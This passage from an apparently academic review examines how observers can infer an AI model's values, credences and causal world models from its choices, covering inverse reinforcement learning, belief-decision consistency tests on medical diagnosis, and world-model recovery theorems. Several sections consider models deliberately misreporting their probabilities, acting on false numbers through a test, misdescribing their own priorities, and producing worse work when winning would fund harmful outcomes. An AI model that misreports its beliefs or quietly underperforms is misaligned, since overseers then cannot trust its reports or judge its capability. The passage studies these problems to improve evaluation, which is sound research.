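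Direct appeals for effort produced the preferred version 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better work. They also responded to some of the promised outcomes. When winning would fund something harmful, their work beat a version with no named outcome only 40.5% of the time. The explanation is probably that a ranking measured by forced choices need not guide other behaviour. The models may instead not have believed in the sponsor, but it is unclear why the harmful outcomes would then have had an effect.

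The harmful outcomes also illustrate a deeper problem. An observer who saw only the worse essays would probably put them down to a lack of skill, when the real cause was what winning would pay for. Risk raises the same question. The portfolio study describes each model by

utility = μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another has 16% and 45%. Qwen 3 (8B), with a β of 0.0031, should take the second. Ministral 3 (8B), with a β of 0.0114, should take the first. Someone who cared only about expected return would call Ministral's choice a mistake, but a cautious investor would not.

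Tak and colleagues induced emotions in models. After a prompt that described fear, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled. Emotion might have disrupted its reasoning or changed its preferences, and psychologists have proposed both explanations for people. Tak and colleagues favour disruption, because the model's choices became slightly less consistent. However, an agent with an extreme dislike of risk would also refuse every gamble. The model may also have been playing the frightened character that the prompt seemed to call for.

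### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They write about *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goals from what it does. They focus on how a machine could learn human values, but the argument applies to any agent.

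They describe an agent in three parts. A *reward function* assigns a number to each act in each situation, representing what the agent wants. A *policy* states what the agent does in each situation. A *planner* turns a reward function into a policy, and so contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner.

Suppose the relief agency's AI agent reads a forecast and sends water tanks north or south. It sends them where the storm will hit, with one exception. If the storm will hit the south but the message mentions the north first, it sends them north. Even an observer who knows this whole policy can explain it in at least five ways:

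| Interpretation | What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Tanks where the storm will hit | Well, except that word order sometimes misleads it |
| Perfect maximiser | To do exactly what it does: reward 1 for each act in its policy, 0 for any other | It always takes the act with the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser | To avoid what it does: reward −1 for each act in its policy, 0 for any other | It always takes the act with the lowest reward |
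| Indifferent | Nothing: reward 0 for every act | It follows the same policy whatever the rewards are |
| Reversed | Tanks where the storm will not hit | It pursues the opposite of what it wants, and word order sometimes misleads it |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle interpretations *degenerate*. The perfect maximiser makes no mistakes, because it wants to send tanks to the wrong place in that situation. The perfect minimiser wants the opposite of everything it does and fails every time. Every reward function fits the policy, because the observer can pair it with a planner that produces this policy from any reward.

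If an observer must act on the agent's behalf and assumes nothing about its planner, she can't rule out a large loss by choosing cautiously. Whatever she does, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes her loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### How this differs from the usual ambiguity

The results of inverse reinforcement learning are somewhat ambiguous even when the agent chooses perfectly. As with utility, the scale and zero point of the rewards are arbitrary, which is harmless.

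A perfect agent's behaviour in a single setting can also fit several goals. A robot that always goes to the kitchen may want coffee or warmth. An observer can find out which by moving the coffee machine. If she knows that the robot chooses perfectly, watching it in enough different settings will settle everything about its values except their scale and zero point.

Moving the machine doesn't reveal what the robot wants if its planner is unknown. If the robot keeps going to the kitchen, it may want warmth, or it may want coffee and be slow to learn. If it follows the machine, it may want coffee, or it may want to avoid coffee and be very bad at avoiding it. Each new observation adds to the policy, and the observer can extend all five interpretations to cover it.

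### Why simplicity does not remove the odd interpretations

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an interpretation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function.

They argue that a degenerate interpretation cannot be much more complex than the natural one. Any program for a planner and a reward function becomes a program for the policy if you add an instruction to apply one to the other. So the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the natural interpretation. A degenerate interpretation needs only the program for the policy and a few extra lines, such as "reward 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else". The reversed interpretation is also about as simple as the natural one, because the two differ by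 only two minus signs.

This shows that simplicity gives at best a near tie. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the natural interpretation of a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it includes which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. The policy does not contain that information. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change her mind when the question is worded differently.

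The argument depends on the programming language, since in a contrived language the natural interpretation could have the shortest program. It is also weaker for simple machines. The natural interpretation of a chess program might be "it wants to win and looks three moves ahead". The degenerate version, "it wants to make whatever moves a program would make that wants to win and looks three moves ahead", contains the natural one and adds to it. In the standard formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of code halves an interpretation's probability, so even a small addition could make the degenerate version much less probable. But nobody has found a comparably short account of when word order, irrelevant options and subject matter will mislead a language model, so a language model resembles the humans in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument more than it resembles the chess program.

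Nobody would believe that the relief agent wants to do whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and that their judgements often match. They conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observing behaviour. An observer of AI systems needs such assumptions too, and there are several ways to supply them.

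### Assuming a model of error

The most common assumption is that mistakes are random. An agent is *noisily rational* if it usually chooses the best act and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. In the standard version, the probability of each act is proportional to e raised to the power of the act's value. Mazeika and colleagues similarly assume that utilities vary randomly from answer to answer.

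Assuming that mistakes are random works badly when the agent repeats the same mistake. Suppose the relief agent sends tanks north 95% of the time when the storm will hit the south and the message mentions the north first. An observer who assumes random mistakes would calculate that the agent values sending them north more than sending them south by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and would conclude that it strongly prefers the wrong place in this situation.

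A more specific model of error can correct this. The portfolio study assumes that being listed first adds a fixed amount to an option's score. Suppose the relief agent values a clinic 1 unit more than a school, and being listed first adds 2 units. The first option then scores 1 + 2 = 3 units higher than the second when the clinic is first, and −1 + 2 = 1 unit higher when the school is first. Half the difference between these margins is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the true gap in value. This correction assumes that the agent does not care about position for its own sake, a normative assumption that hardly anyone would dispute.

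Most incoherent choices are harder to classify. When adding an inferior third option changes a choice, the cause may be a mistake or a value. For example, a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will take a slice he previously passed over once a larger one is added. If an observer wrongly treats this pattern as an error, her account will omit part of what the agent values, and collecting more data will make her more confident in that account.

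She could instead treat a model's answers after reasoning as its real preferences and its quick answers as slips. People usually treat considered judgements this way, and reasoning does tend to reduce contradictions. But reasoning also moved Qwen3-4B towards maximising expected money, and that may not have corrected a mistake. The model may have switched to a textbook method because the question looked like a textbook problem.

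### Learning the errors from known goals

An observer can learn how an agent errs by giving it a goal and recording its mistakes. She might tell the relief agent to deliver as much water as possible to people in the storm's path. If the agent still sends tanks north whenever the message mentions the north first, she has good evidence that word order misleads it. She can then correct for this error when she studies what the agent does without instructions, when she doesn't know its goal.

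This method suits language models well because researchers can assign them thousands of goals, in words or by training. The portfolio study trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to have specific levels of risk aversion, and the model's choices closely matched those targets. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another approach as promising, which is to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

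The method assumes that the agent really adopts the assigned goal. If it adopts the goal only partly, the observer will mistake its remaining goals for errors. The method also assumes that the agent errs in the same way when it pursues its own goals. The results of Ajayi and colleagues make this second assumption doubtful. Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed their test in every case about life and species, but in only 47% of cases about religion. An observer who learned the model's errors from the cases about life and species would expect almost none in the cases about religion, and would mistake its contradictions there for strange values.

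She could reduce this risk by assigning goals within each subject. For religion, she could tell the model to choose as a person with stated religious views would. If the contradictions remained, they would probably come from how the model handles such questions, but if they disappeared, the model may have no settled values of its own on the subject. Both conclusions depend on the model playing the assigned person as capably as it answers for itself.

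### Elliott's theorem for irrational agents

Elliott has proved a representation theorem for agents that are frequently irrational. Such an agent may have credences that break the laws of probability, miss logical consequences of its beliefs, and fail to maximise expected utility in most of its choices. It only has to maximise expected utility over a limited class of simple gambles, which the observer uses to measure its credences and utilities.

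Suppose again that 100 hours of computing time have utility 1 for an agent and no hours have utility 0. The agent values "100 hours if it rains, otherwise none" at 0.5, and "100 hours if it stays dry, otherwise none" at 0.7. Its credences in rain and dry weather are then 0.5 and 0.7, which add up to more than 1. Savage's axioms rule out such an agent, but Elliott's approach lets the observer attribute the incoherence to the agent's beliefs. The approach also answers the complaint that an agent that broke the usual axioms would have no credences at all.

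For language models, choices between two sums of money or two portfolios are good candidates for the simple class, because models rarely contradict themselves there once the researcher corrects for the position of the options. But the prompt must stay the same, since a few words about fear changed how Qwen3-4B treated the same gambles. And the more an observer wants to learn about subjects such as religion or personal freedom, the more she has to use outcomes involving those subjects as prizes, and models contradict themselves most in these choices.

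The theorem does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the observer has to assume that the agent chooses well within the simple class. An agent whose utilities were all reversed, and who always chose the gamble it valued least, would make exactly the same choices as one that chose well. An observer who assumed that this agent chose well would get all its utilities backwards but still measure its credences correctly. Each credence is a ratio of two differences in utility, and reversing every utility changes the sign of both. In Ramsey's experiment, the credence in rain was (0.25 − 0)/(1 − 0), and with reversed utilities it is (−0.25 − 0)/(−1 − 0), which is also 0.25.

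## Do an AI's stated beliefs explain its decisions?

A researcher can ask a language model how likely it thinks an event is. If the answer is the model's credence, its values also become easier to identify, because she no longer has to infer both beliefs and values from the same choices. But the stated probability may be unconnected with how the model decides. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this connection that assumes no particular utility function.

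### Comparing statements with decisions

They ask a model for a probability in one conversation and for a decision about the same case in another, then compare both with the truth, which the model never sees. Suppose a model reads patients' records and gives 100 of them a probability of 0.3 of being ill. In separate conversations it diagnoses the same patients:

| Diagnosis | Patients | Actually ill |
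|---|---|---|
| Ill | 40 | 24 |
| Healthy | 60 | 6 |

Illness is six times as common among the patients the model called ill as among the rest. An agent that knew only "0.3" about these patients could not have sorted them so well, so the decisions must draw on information that the stated probability leaves out. This violates the test's *sufficiency* condition, which requires that an observer who already knows the stated probability learn nothing more about the truth from the action. The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate. If 60 of the 100 patients were ill, the model would pass as long as illness was equally common in both groups.

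The *monotonicity* condition requires choices to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. With only two diagnoses, this could mean that the model calls patients ill more often. If it can also defer, it may sensibly defer more at first and then less, so the observer gives each action a score, equal to its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. The average score must never fall as the stated probability rises. Suppose the scores are 1 for "ill", 0.4 for deferring and 0 for "healthy". A model that chooses these 10%, 30% and 60% of the time has an average score of 0.22. At a higher stated probability, it might choose them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, which raises the average to 0.66.

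The observer doesn't know the real scores, so a computer searches for any set that would explain the model's decisions given its stated probabilities. The model fails only if no such set exists. This test is so lenient that a model would pass even if it called patients ill *less* often as its stated probability of illness rose, because its decisions would fit the scores of an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses.

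### The agents behind the test

The two conditions come from a theory of agents that choose well on the whole but not perfectly. A *perturbed utility maximiser* picks a probability for each act instead of picking one act outright. It chooses the mix of probabilities that maximises

average expected utility of the acts − cost of the mix.

Because of the cost, the agent has a reason to sometimes choose acts other than the best one. One common cost function produces a noisily rational agent, which makes large mistakes less often than small ones. Another penalises departures from a default policy, as many methods for training language models do. The theory also covers agents whose utilities vary randomly from one choice to the next.

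Any such agent satisfies sufficiency with respect to its own credences. A patient's record affects the agent's choice only through the agent's credence that the patient is ill. If the agent has the same credence for two patients, it therefore chooses each act with the same probability for both, and which act results is a matter of chance unrelated to the illness.

To see why it satisfies monotonicity, take a patient for whom the agent has credence p and chooses mix q, and another for whom it has a higher credence p′ and chooses mix q′. Each mix is the best one for its own patient, so swapping them could not raise the agent's total. The swap leaves the total cost unchanged, so the costs cancel, which leaves

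(p′ − p) × (average score of q′ − average score of q) ≥ 0.

Since p′ is greater than p, the average score cannot fall.

Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse. If the choices are monotone, a theorem by the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar shows that some cost function makes each observed mix the best one at its stated probability. If the choices also satisfy sufficiency, an agent with that cost function, and with the stated probabilities as its credences, would produce the same pattern of statements, actions and truths. The two conditions together are therefore necessary and sufficient for the pattern to fit some such agent that holds the stated beliefs. Strictly, the converse needs a slightly wider class of agents, which may be indifferent between several mixes. This class includes ordinary expected utility maximisers, for whom every mix has zero cost.

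### What passing and failing leave open

This is a representation theorem for stated beliefs, but the beliefs it supports are far from unique. If a model meets the two conditions with its stated probabilities, it also meets them with the square of each one, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. For a yes-or-no question, the conditions depend only on how the patients are grouped and ordered, and squaring changes neither. Meeting the conditions therefore supports the order of the stated probabilities but not their size.

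Passing also doesn't rule out deliberate misreporting. A model that halved every credence before stating it would pass for the same reason. A more sophisticated model could act on its false numbers throughout the test. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to refute the report than to proving that the model holds the belief.

Failing the test is ambiguous too. The theorem lets utility depend on the act and on whether the patient is ill (state-dependent utility), but not on the rest of the patient's record. A model whose utility does depend on the rest of the record could therefore fail even if it acts on its stated beliefs. Without this restriction, though, any behaviour would fit any stated belief, because the observer could treat the model as Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect maximiser, whose utility is highest for whatever it does.

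But a model's values might depend on the record. For example, a model might have credence 0.3 that a patient is ill, whether the patient is old or young, although the old are ill more often. It might also diagnose illness more readily in the old because it thinks missing it there is worse. Its decisions would then help to predict who is ill, and it would fail the test despite stating its credences honestly. Yamin and colleagues count any such tendency as part of the model's beliefs, on the grounds that no observation could distinguish it from a belief. This convention makes sense for someone who wants to extract all the information a model has, but it means that failing the test doesn't prove the model is hiding anything.

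### Sixteen tests on medical diagnosis

The experiment covered four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. It tested four model settings: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each setting judged 200 cases per task, repeating each case five times, and could diagnose the patient as ill or healthy, or defer.

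All 16 combinations of task and model failed sufficiency. To measure how large the failures were, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict the truth from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the prediction error.

| Model | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.19% |
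| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.11% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.89% |

The reduction was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. So the stated probabilities always left something out, but often too little to help predict the illness.

The results fit monotonicity better. Nine combinations were strictly monotone, and six were consistent with a weaker version that allows the average score to stay level while the choices change. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated the condition.

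Some of the sufficiency failures may come from noise. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the stated probabilities typically varied by about 0.1. If a model's credence is 0.3 but its stated probability is sometimes 0.2 or 0.4, its decision will carry information about that credence that the stated probability lacks, even without any concealment.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

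Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a stated probability as one imperfect measurement of a belief. For each case, they asked nine models three questions about probability and 13 that called for a decision. The cases concerned kidney disease, players in the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They then inferred a single number for each case from some of a model's answers and tested whether it predicted the others.

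It did this well for the most capable models, and a single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Decisions also added little information about the truth once the inferred belief was known. This is an easier test than Yamin and colleagues', though, because the inferred belief already uses information from the decisions.

Weaker models were sensitive to wording. A researcher can tell a model to screen a patient if the probability of illness is at least 20%, tell it that missing an illness is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, or offer it a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not. An agent that maximises expected points should start screening or betting at a credence of 0.2 in all three cases. Weaker models' thresholds differed between the three, and were often higher for the bet. The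 strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little of this sensitivity.

The inferred beliefs also depended on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers on a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model may therefore reach different beliefs if it is asked for its probability in one conversation and its decision in another. This is another way it could fail sufficiency while reporting its beliefs honestly.

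### Giving the model its costs

A researcher can check the size of a stated probability, as well as its order, by telling the model the penalty for each kind of mistake. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models a table of past cases and asked for the probability that a new case would be positive. In separate conversations, they asked the models to label the case under nine sets of penalties. These made "positive" the better label at credences above 0.1 for the first set, 0.2 for the second, and so on up to 0.9. A model with a credence of 0.37 should label the case positive under the first three sets and negative under the rest. From that switch, the researcher can infer a credence between 0.3 and 0.4 and compare it with the stated one.

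Some models had no single switch point. The table shows how often each model had one on the simplest version of the task and on the hardest, where the cases had five features.

| Model | Simplest task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama 4, with reasoning | 100% | 56.3% |
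| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71.4% | 44.5% |

With medium reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose the action implied by its stated probability in 98.4% of cases. When Sun and colleagues removed the table and gave it only that probability, it chose the implied action every time, so in the few mismatched cases it had probably used a slightly different probability when deciding. Without reasoning, it chose the implied action in 87.0% of cases. Supplying the probability raised this only to 87.7%, so the model seems to have had trouble applying the costs.

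The agreement is impressive, but the task is unusual because a model that reasons can calculate the frequency from the table in each conversation. The match may therefore show that the model can do the same calculation twice. It is weaker evidence that the model's stated probabilities would match its decisions on questions where no such calculation is possible.

Training can also weaken the link between a model's stated beliefs and its decisions. When Sun and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, only for good decisions about hail warnings, its average loss fell by 0.184 on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. Improvements in the probabilities it stated accounted for only 0.020 of that drop. A developer who trains a model on results alone may therefore get better decisions but still get poor explanations of them.

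### Using stated beliefs to find values

If a model's stated probabilities are its credences, we can infer its utilities from its choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models contracts to write code that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models stated their chance of success and then accepted or declined. All of them were overconfident, but they fairly consistently accepted when the stated chance was above some threshold.

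At the threshold, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If it has no money yet and its threshold is 0.6, then

0.6 × u(1) + 0.4 × u(−1) = u(0).

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −1.5, so losing a dollar lowers the model's utility one and a half times as much as gaining a dollar raises it. Every model Barkan and colleagues tested was risk-averse in this way.

The same threshold would fit a risk-neutral model that states 0.6 when its credence is 0.5. After a few contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those it was offered, although its stated chances of success had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to strong risk aversion, but the model's actual confidence may have fallen further than its stated confidence. They also asked for the probability and the decision in the same reply, so a model might have made its decision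 fit the number it had just written.

A follow-up study suggests that this worry is serious. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) returned to the four diagnosis tasks and estimated how heavily each model weighs a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral in its decisions. They then checked how often the model's decisions were the best ones given its stated probabilities and these estimated weights, and repeated the check with the model's stated weights.

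| Model | Costs the model described | Costs inferred from its choices | Inferred costs, with its stated probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

Except perhaps for Llama, the models described their own priorities badly. Putting a model's stated probability in the prompt made its decisions much more consistent, but it also made the model defer less, which changed the inferred costs. Agreement between a stated probability and a decision in the same reply is therefore poor evidence of how the model would decide without that number.

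Yamin and colleagues found that adding random noise to the stated probabilities barely changed their estimates of how bad the model considers each outcome, but a systematic distortion would change them a great deal. If we ignore the option to defer, a model that starts diagnosing illness at a stated probability of 0.2 seems to treat a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If the model halves its credences before stating them, it actually starts diagnosing illness at a credence of 0.4, and a missed illness is only 1.5 times as bad to it as a false alarm.

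The researcher could try to detect this by stating the costs herself, as Sun and colleagues do, and seeing where the model switches. But on the diagnosis tasks, the models only partly adopted the stated costs. The inferred costs moved away from those in the prompt in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. So if a model switches in the wrong place, it could be misreporting its beliefs or still using its own costs.

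## What behaviour reveals about choices in new situations

Someone who only wants to predict a model's decisions may not care whether it misreports its beliefs or weighs outcomes by its own values, as long as new situations resemble those already observed. The difference matters in unfamiliar situations, because explanations that fit all the observed choices can lead to different predictions about new ones.

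Changes of wording and subject do little to weaken predictions of a model's decisions, at least for capable models. Smolin and Wilder fitted a rule linking a model's beliefs to its decisions in two of their three domains, then used it to predict decisions in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions put nearly all pairs of cases in the right order and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the decisions. This suggests that capable models act on their beliefs in much the same way across subjects. But the beliefs again came from the model's other answers about each case, so the result doesn't show what a model would believe if the world changed.

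### Two causal models that fit the same data

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* asks how well an observer can predict a very competent agent. The observer knows the agent's utility and knows that it chooses whatever is best according to its own beliefs. But she doesn't know its *causal model*, which specifies how each variable, such as a patient's recovery, depends on other variables and on hidden factors. An *intervention* sets a variable to a fixed value, regardless of what normally determines it, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its causal model gives the right probabilities for the results of every option it could take there.

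In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Its utility is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Recovery also depends on the patient's blood pressure and on which of five equally common types the patient belongs to. Nobody can see a patient's type. The table shows which treatment would cure each type. The last two columns give the predictions of two causal models for patients who take a second drug that gives them all healthy blood pressure.

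| Patient type | Healthy blood pressure in training | Cured in training by | Cured with the second drug, model 1 | Cured with the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | No | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | No | A | B | A |
| 4 | Yes | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | No | Neither | B | A |

In training, A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%. Both models fit these results perfectly, so an agent with either model is grounded and prefers B. With the second drug, A cures 20% and B cures 80% under model 1, while A cures 80% and B cures 40% under model 2. An agent with model 1 would therefore keep using B, but an agent with model 2 would switch to A.

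The models disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, who did not have healthy blood pressure in training. No training data could show how these patients would respond if their blood pressure were healthy.

The observer can still calculate how much the agent might prefer one treatment to the other. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4. B cures both types and A cures only type 4, which gives B an advantage of 0.2. If the other 60% of patients all recover only with A, B's overall advantage is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If they all recover only with B, it is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so A's advantage is −0.8. The paper's lower bounds on the *preference gap*, the difference in expected utility according to the agent's own model, are therefore −0.4 for B and −0.8 for A. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other's lower bound were above zero. Both are below zero, so she can't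 rule out either.

### When an observer can rule out a choice

According to the paper's first theorem, an observer can rule out an option exactly when some alternative would beat it even in the worst case, where the alternative fails and the option succeeds wherever the training data do not show what would happen.

Suppose that 80% of the training patients had healthy blood pressure, and that B cured 90% of those patients while A cured 50%. With the second drug, B would cure at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all patients, and A would cure at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60%. The observer could then be sure that the agent would not choose A. But if only 40% of the training patients had healthy blood pressure, she couldn't rule out A even if B had cured all of them and A none, because B might cure only those 40% while A cured the other 60%.

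Watching the agent in several environments narrows the bounds. But if the agent learns that the causes of blood pressure have changed, and the observer doesn't know how, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value, regardless of the training data. In one of the paper's examples, the bounds are −0.55 and −1 even when the observer and the agent know how common each blood pressure reading will be among the new patients.

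The paper also relaxes the assumptions about the agent. If its beliefs about training can be slightly wrong, the bounds in the medical example fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. The agent might also care about its own notion of health instead of recovery. If at least 90% of patients who recover also count as healthy by that notion, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how recovery relates to the agent's notion of health, both bounds are −1, and she can learn nothing from the agent's past behaviour about what it will do.

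### Beliefs about fairness and harm

The observer might also want to know whether the agent believes its decisions are unfair or harmful. Under the paper's definitions, the answer depends on what would have happened to the same patient in other circumstances.

A decision is fair to a woman, for example, if she would have done equally well as a man. Suppose 70% of women recover with a certain treatment. The agent might believe that all the women would have recovered if they had been men, or that none would. The difference between their recovery rate as men and their actual rate could therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so the agent's behaviour can never show that it considers its decisions unfair, or even nearly fair.

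A treatment harms a patient if she would have done better with the alternative. Behaviour can reveal limits on how many patients an agent believes a treatment harms. If B cures 90% of patients, a grounded agent can't believe that B harms more than the other 10%. But if B cures 60% and A cures 40%, the agent may believe that B harms nobody, or that it harms all the patients whom A would have cured, who make up 40% of the total.

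### Learning a causal model from many environments

An observer can learn much more from an agent that copes with many changes to its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that chooses well after a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. They also show how to reconstruct that model from the agent's choices.

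The medical agent illustrates the idea. Suppose the observer tells it that a proportion q of its patients take the second drug, without saying which ones. When nobody takes the drug, B is better by 0.2. According to model 2, A is better by 0.4 when everybody takes it. An agent with model 2 should therefore be indifferent when

0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.4 × q,

which gives q = 1/3. It should choose B below that proportion and A above it, while an agent with model 1 should always choose B. Richens and Everitt look for such switching points across many changes and use them to work out which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. If the agent's choices fall slightly short of the best ones, the errors in these probabilities are at most roughly proportional to the shortfall.

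The observer has to know the agent's utility. The agent has to know what has changed and cope with changes to every variable that affects its utility, which is a lot to ask of any real system. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal part of its causal model. Their proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as estimating a patient's risk, but they expect it to extend to decisions that do, such as choosing a treatment.

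Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward whose patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to keep judging their risks well, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

### Learning a world model from many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the agent's goal. They define a *world model* as the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

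Suppose a delivery robot can try a shortcut that leads to the depot with probability p. To find p, the observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Turn left first, then try the shortcut ten times and reach the depot at most k times.
- Turn right first, then try the shortcut ten times and reach the depot more than k times.

The robot's first turn commits it to one of these. Turning right gives it the better chance when k is low, and turning left does when k is high. The best choice changes at the median number of successes, which is close to 10 × p, so if the robot starts turning left when k reaches 7, p is about 0.7. The observer can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

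Like Savage's bets, these goals let the observer infer from the robot's choices which of two events it considers more likely. They also avoid the problem of state-dependent utility, because the robot achieves the same goal either way. This assumes the robot really adopts the goal the observer gives it.

The proof assumes a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, and probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must see which state it is in and must not choose at random. It also has to achieve each goal with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible, but it doesn't have to satisfy Savage's axioms. If the goal involves N attempts, the error in the estimate of p is at most

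√(p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ))).

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error in the estimate of p is about 0.15 for 10 attempts and 0.05 for 100. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent would reveal p to within about 0.05 if the goal involved 1,000 attempts.

By contrast, an agent that cares only about the next step reveals nothing about the size of these probabilities, because it can choose well by knowing only which action is most likely to work.

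Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The procedure's average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This is encouraging, but 20 states is very few compared with the number of situations a language model may face.

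Language models usually choose partly at random, which the original theorem doesn't allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to agents that see only part of their environment. If an agent randomises, an observer can recover only a less accurate world model, and δ has to be below 1/2.

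### Which bets reveal a probability

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes only that an agent does well on average, and allows random choices and hidden states. He finds that an observer can't learn enough by asking the agent to bet for or against an event, because an agent that always bets correctly shows only whether the event is more likely than not. It might make the same bets whether the probability was 0.6 or 0.9.

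As in Savage's method, the observer can find the probability by letting the agent choose between a bet on the event and each of several lotteries with known chances of winning. Nayebi proves that, if she spaces these chances evenly, the average squared error of her estimates is at most

2 × average regret + 1/(4K²),

where K is the number of lotteries and *regret* is the fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible chance of success. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. With an average regret of only 1%, this limit rises to 0.15, so the agent has to be very good for the estimates to be precise.

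Even perfect choices in such tests don't reveal what would have happened to the same individual after a different action. If treatments A and B each cure half of all patients, they may cure the same half or opposite halves. An agent could believe either of these and make the same correct predictions about both treatments. More tests of this kind would therefore not show whether the agent thinks it is harming some of its patients.

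### Why the results do not conflict

The medical agent has correct beliefs about one environment, whereas Richens and Everitt's agents choose well in many. Giving the medical agent more goals in the same hospital might not help. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in an environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It does need to know this to cope with changes to the environment. An observer who wants to predict what the medical agent will do when patients take the second drug should therefore watch it in a hospital where some patients already take that drug.

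The positive results also infer beliefs from success. They show that an agent's choices contain accurate information about its environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. An agent with false beliefs might choose sensibly given those beliefs and still fail. Richens and colleagues note that their procedure would recover such an agent's world model if the observer assumed that it chose well given its own beliefs. This is closer to what Savage wanted to measure, but the assumption is harder to check. An observer can count how often an agent succeeds, but she would already have to know its beliefs to judge whether it chose well given them.

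| Work | What the observer learns about beliefs | What she must already know about values |
|---|---|---|
| *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* | How far the agent might prefer one option to another in a new situation | The agent's utility, or how closely it follows something she can measure |
| Richens and Everitt | A causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility | The agent's utility |
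| Richens and colleagues | The probability of each result of each action | That the agent pursues the goals she gives it |
| Nayebi | The probabilities of the events she tests | That the agent tries to win its bets |

### What stays open about values

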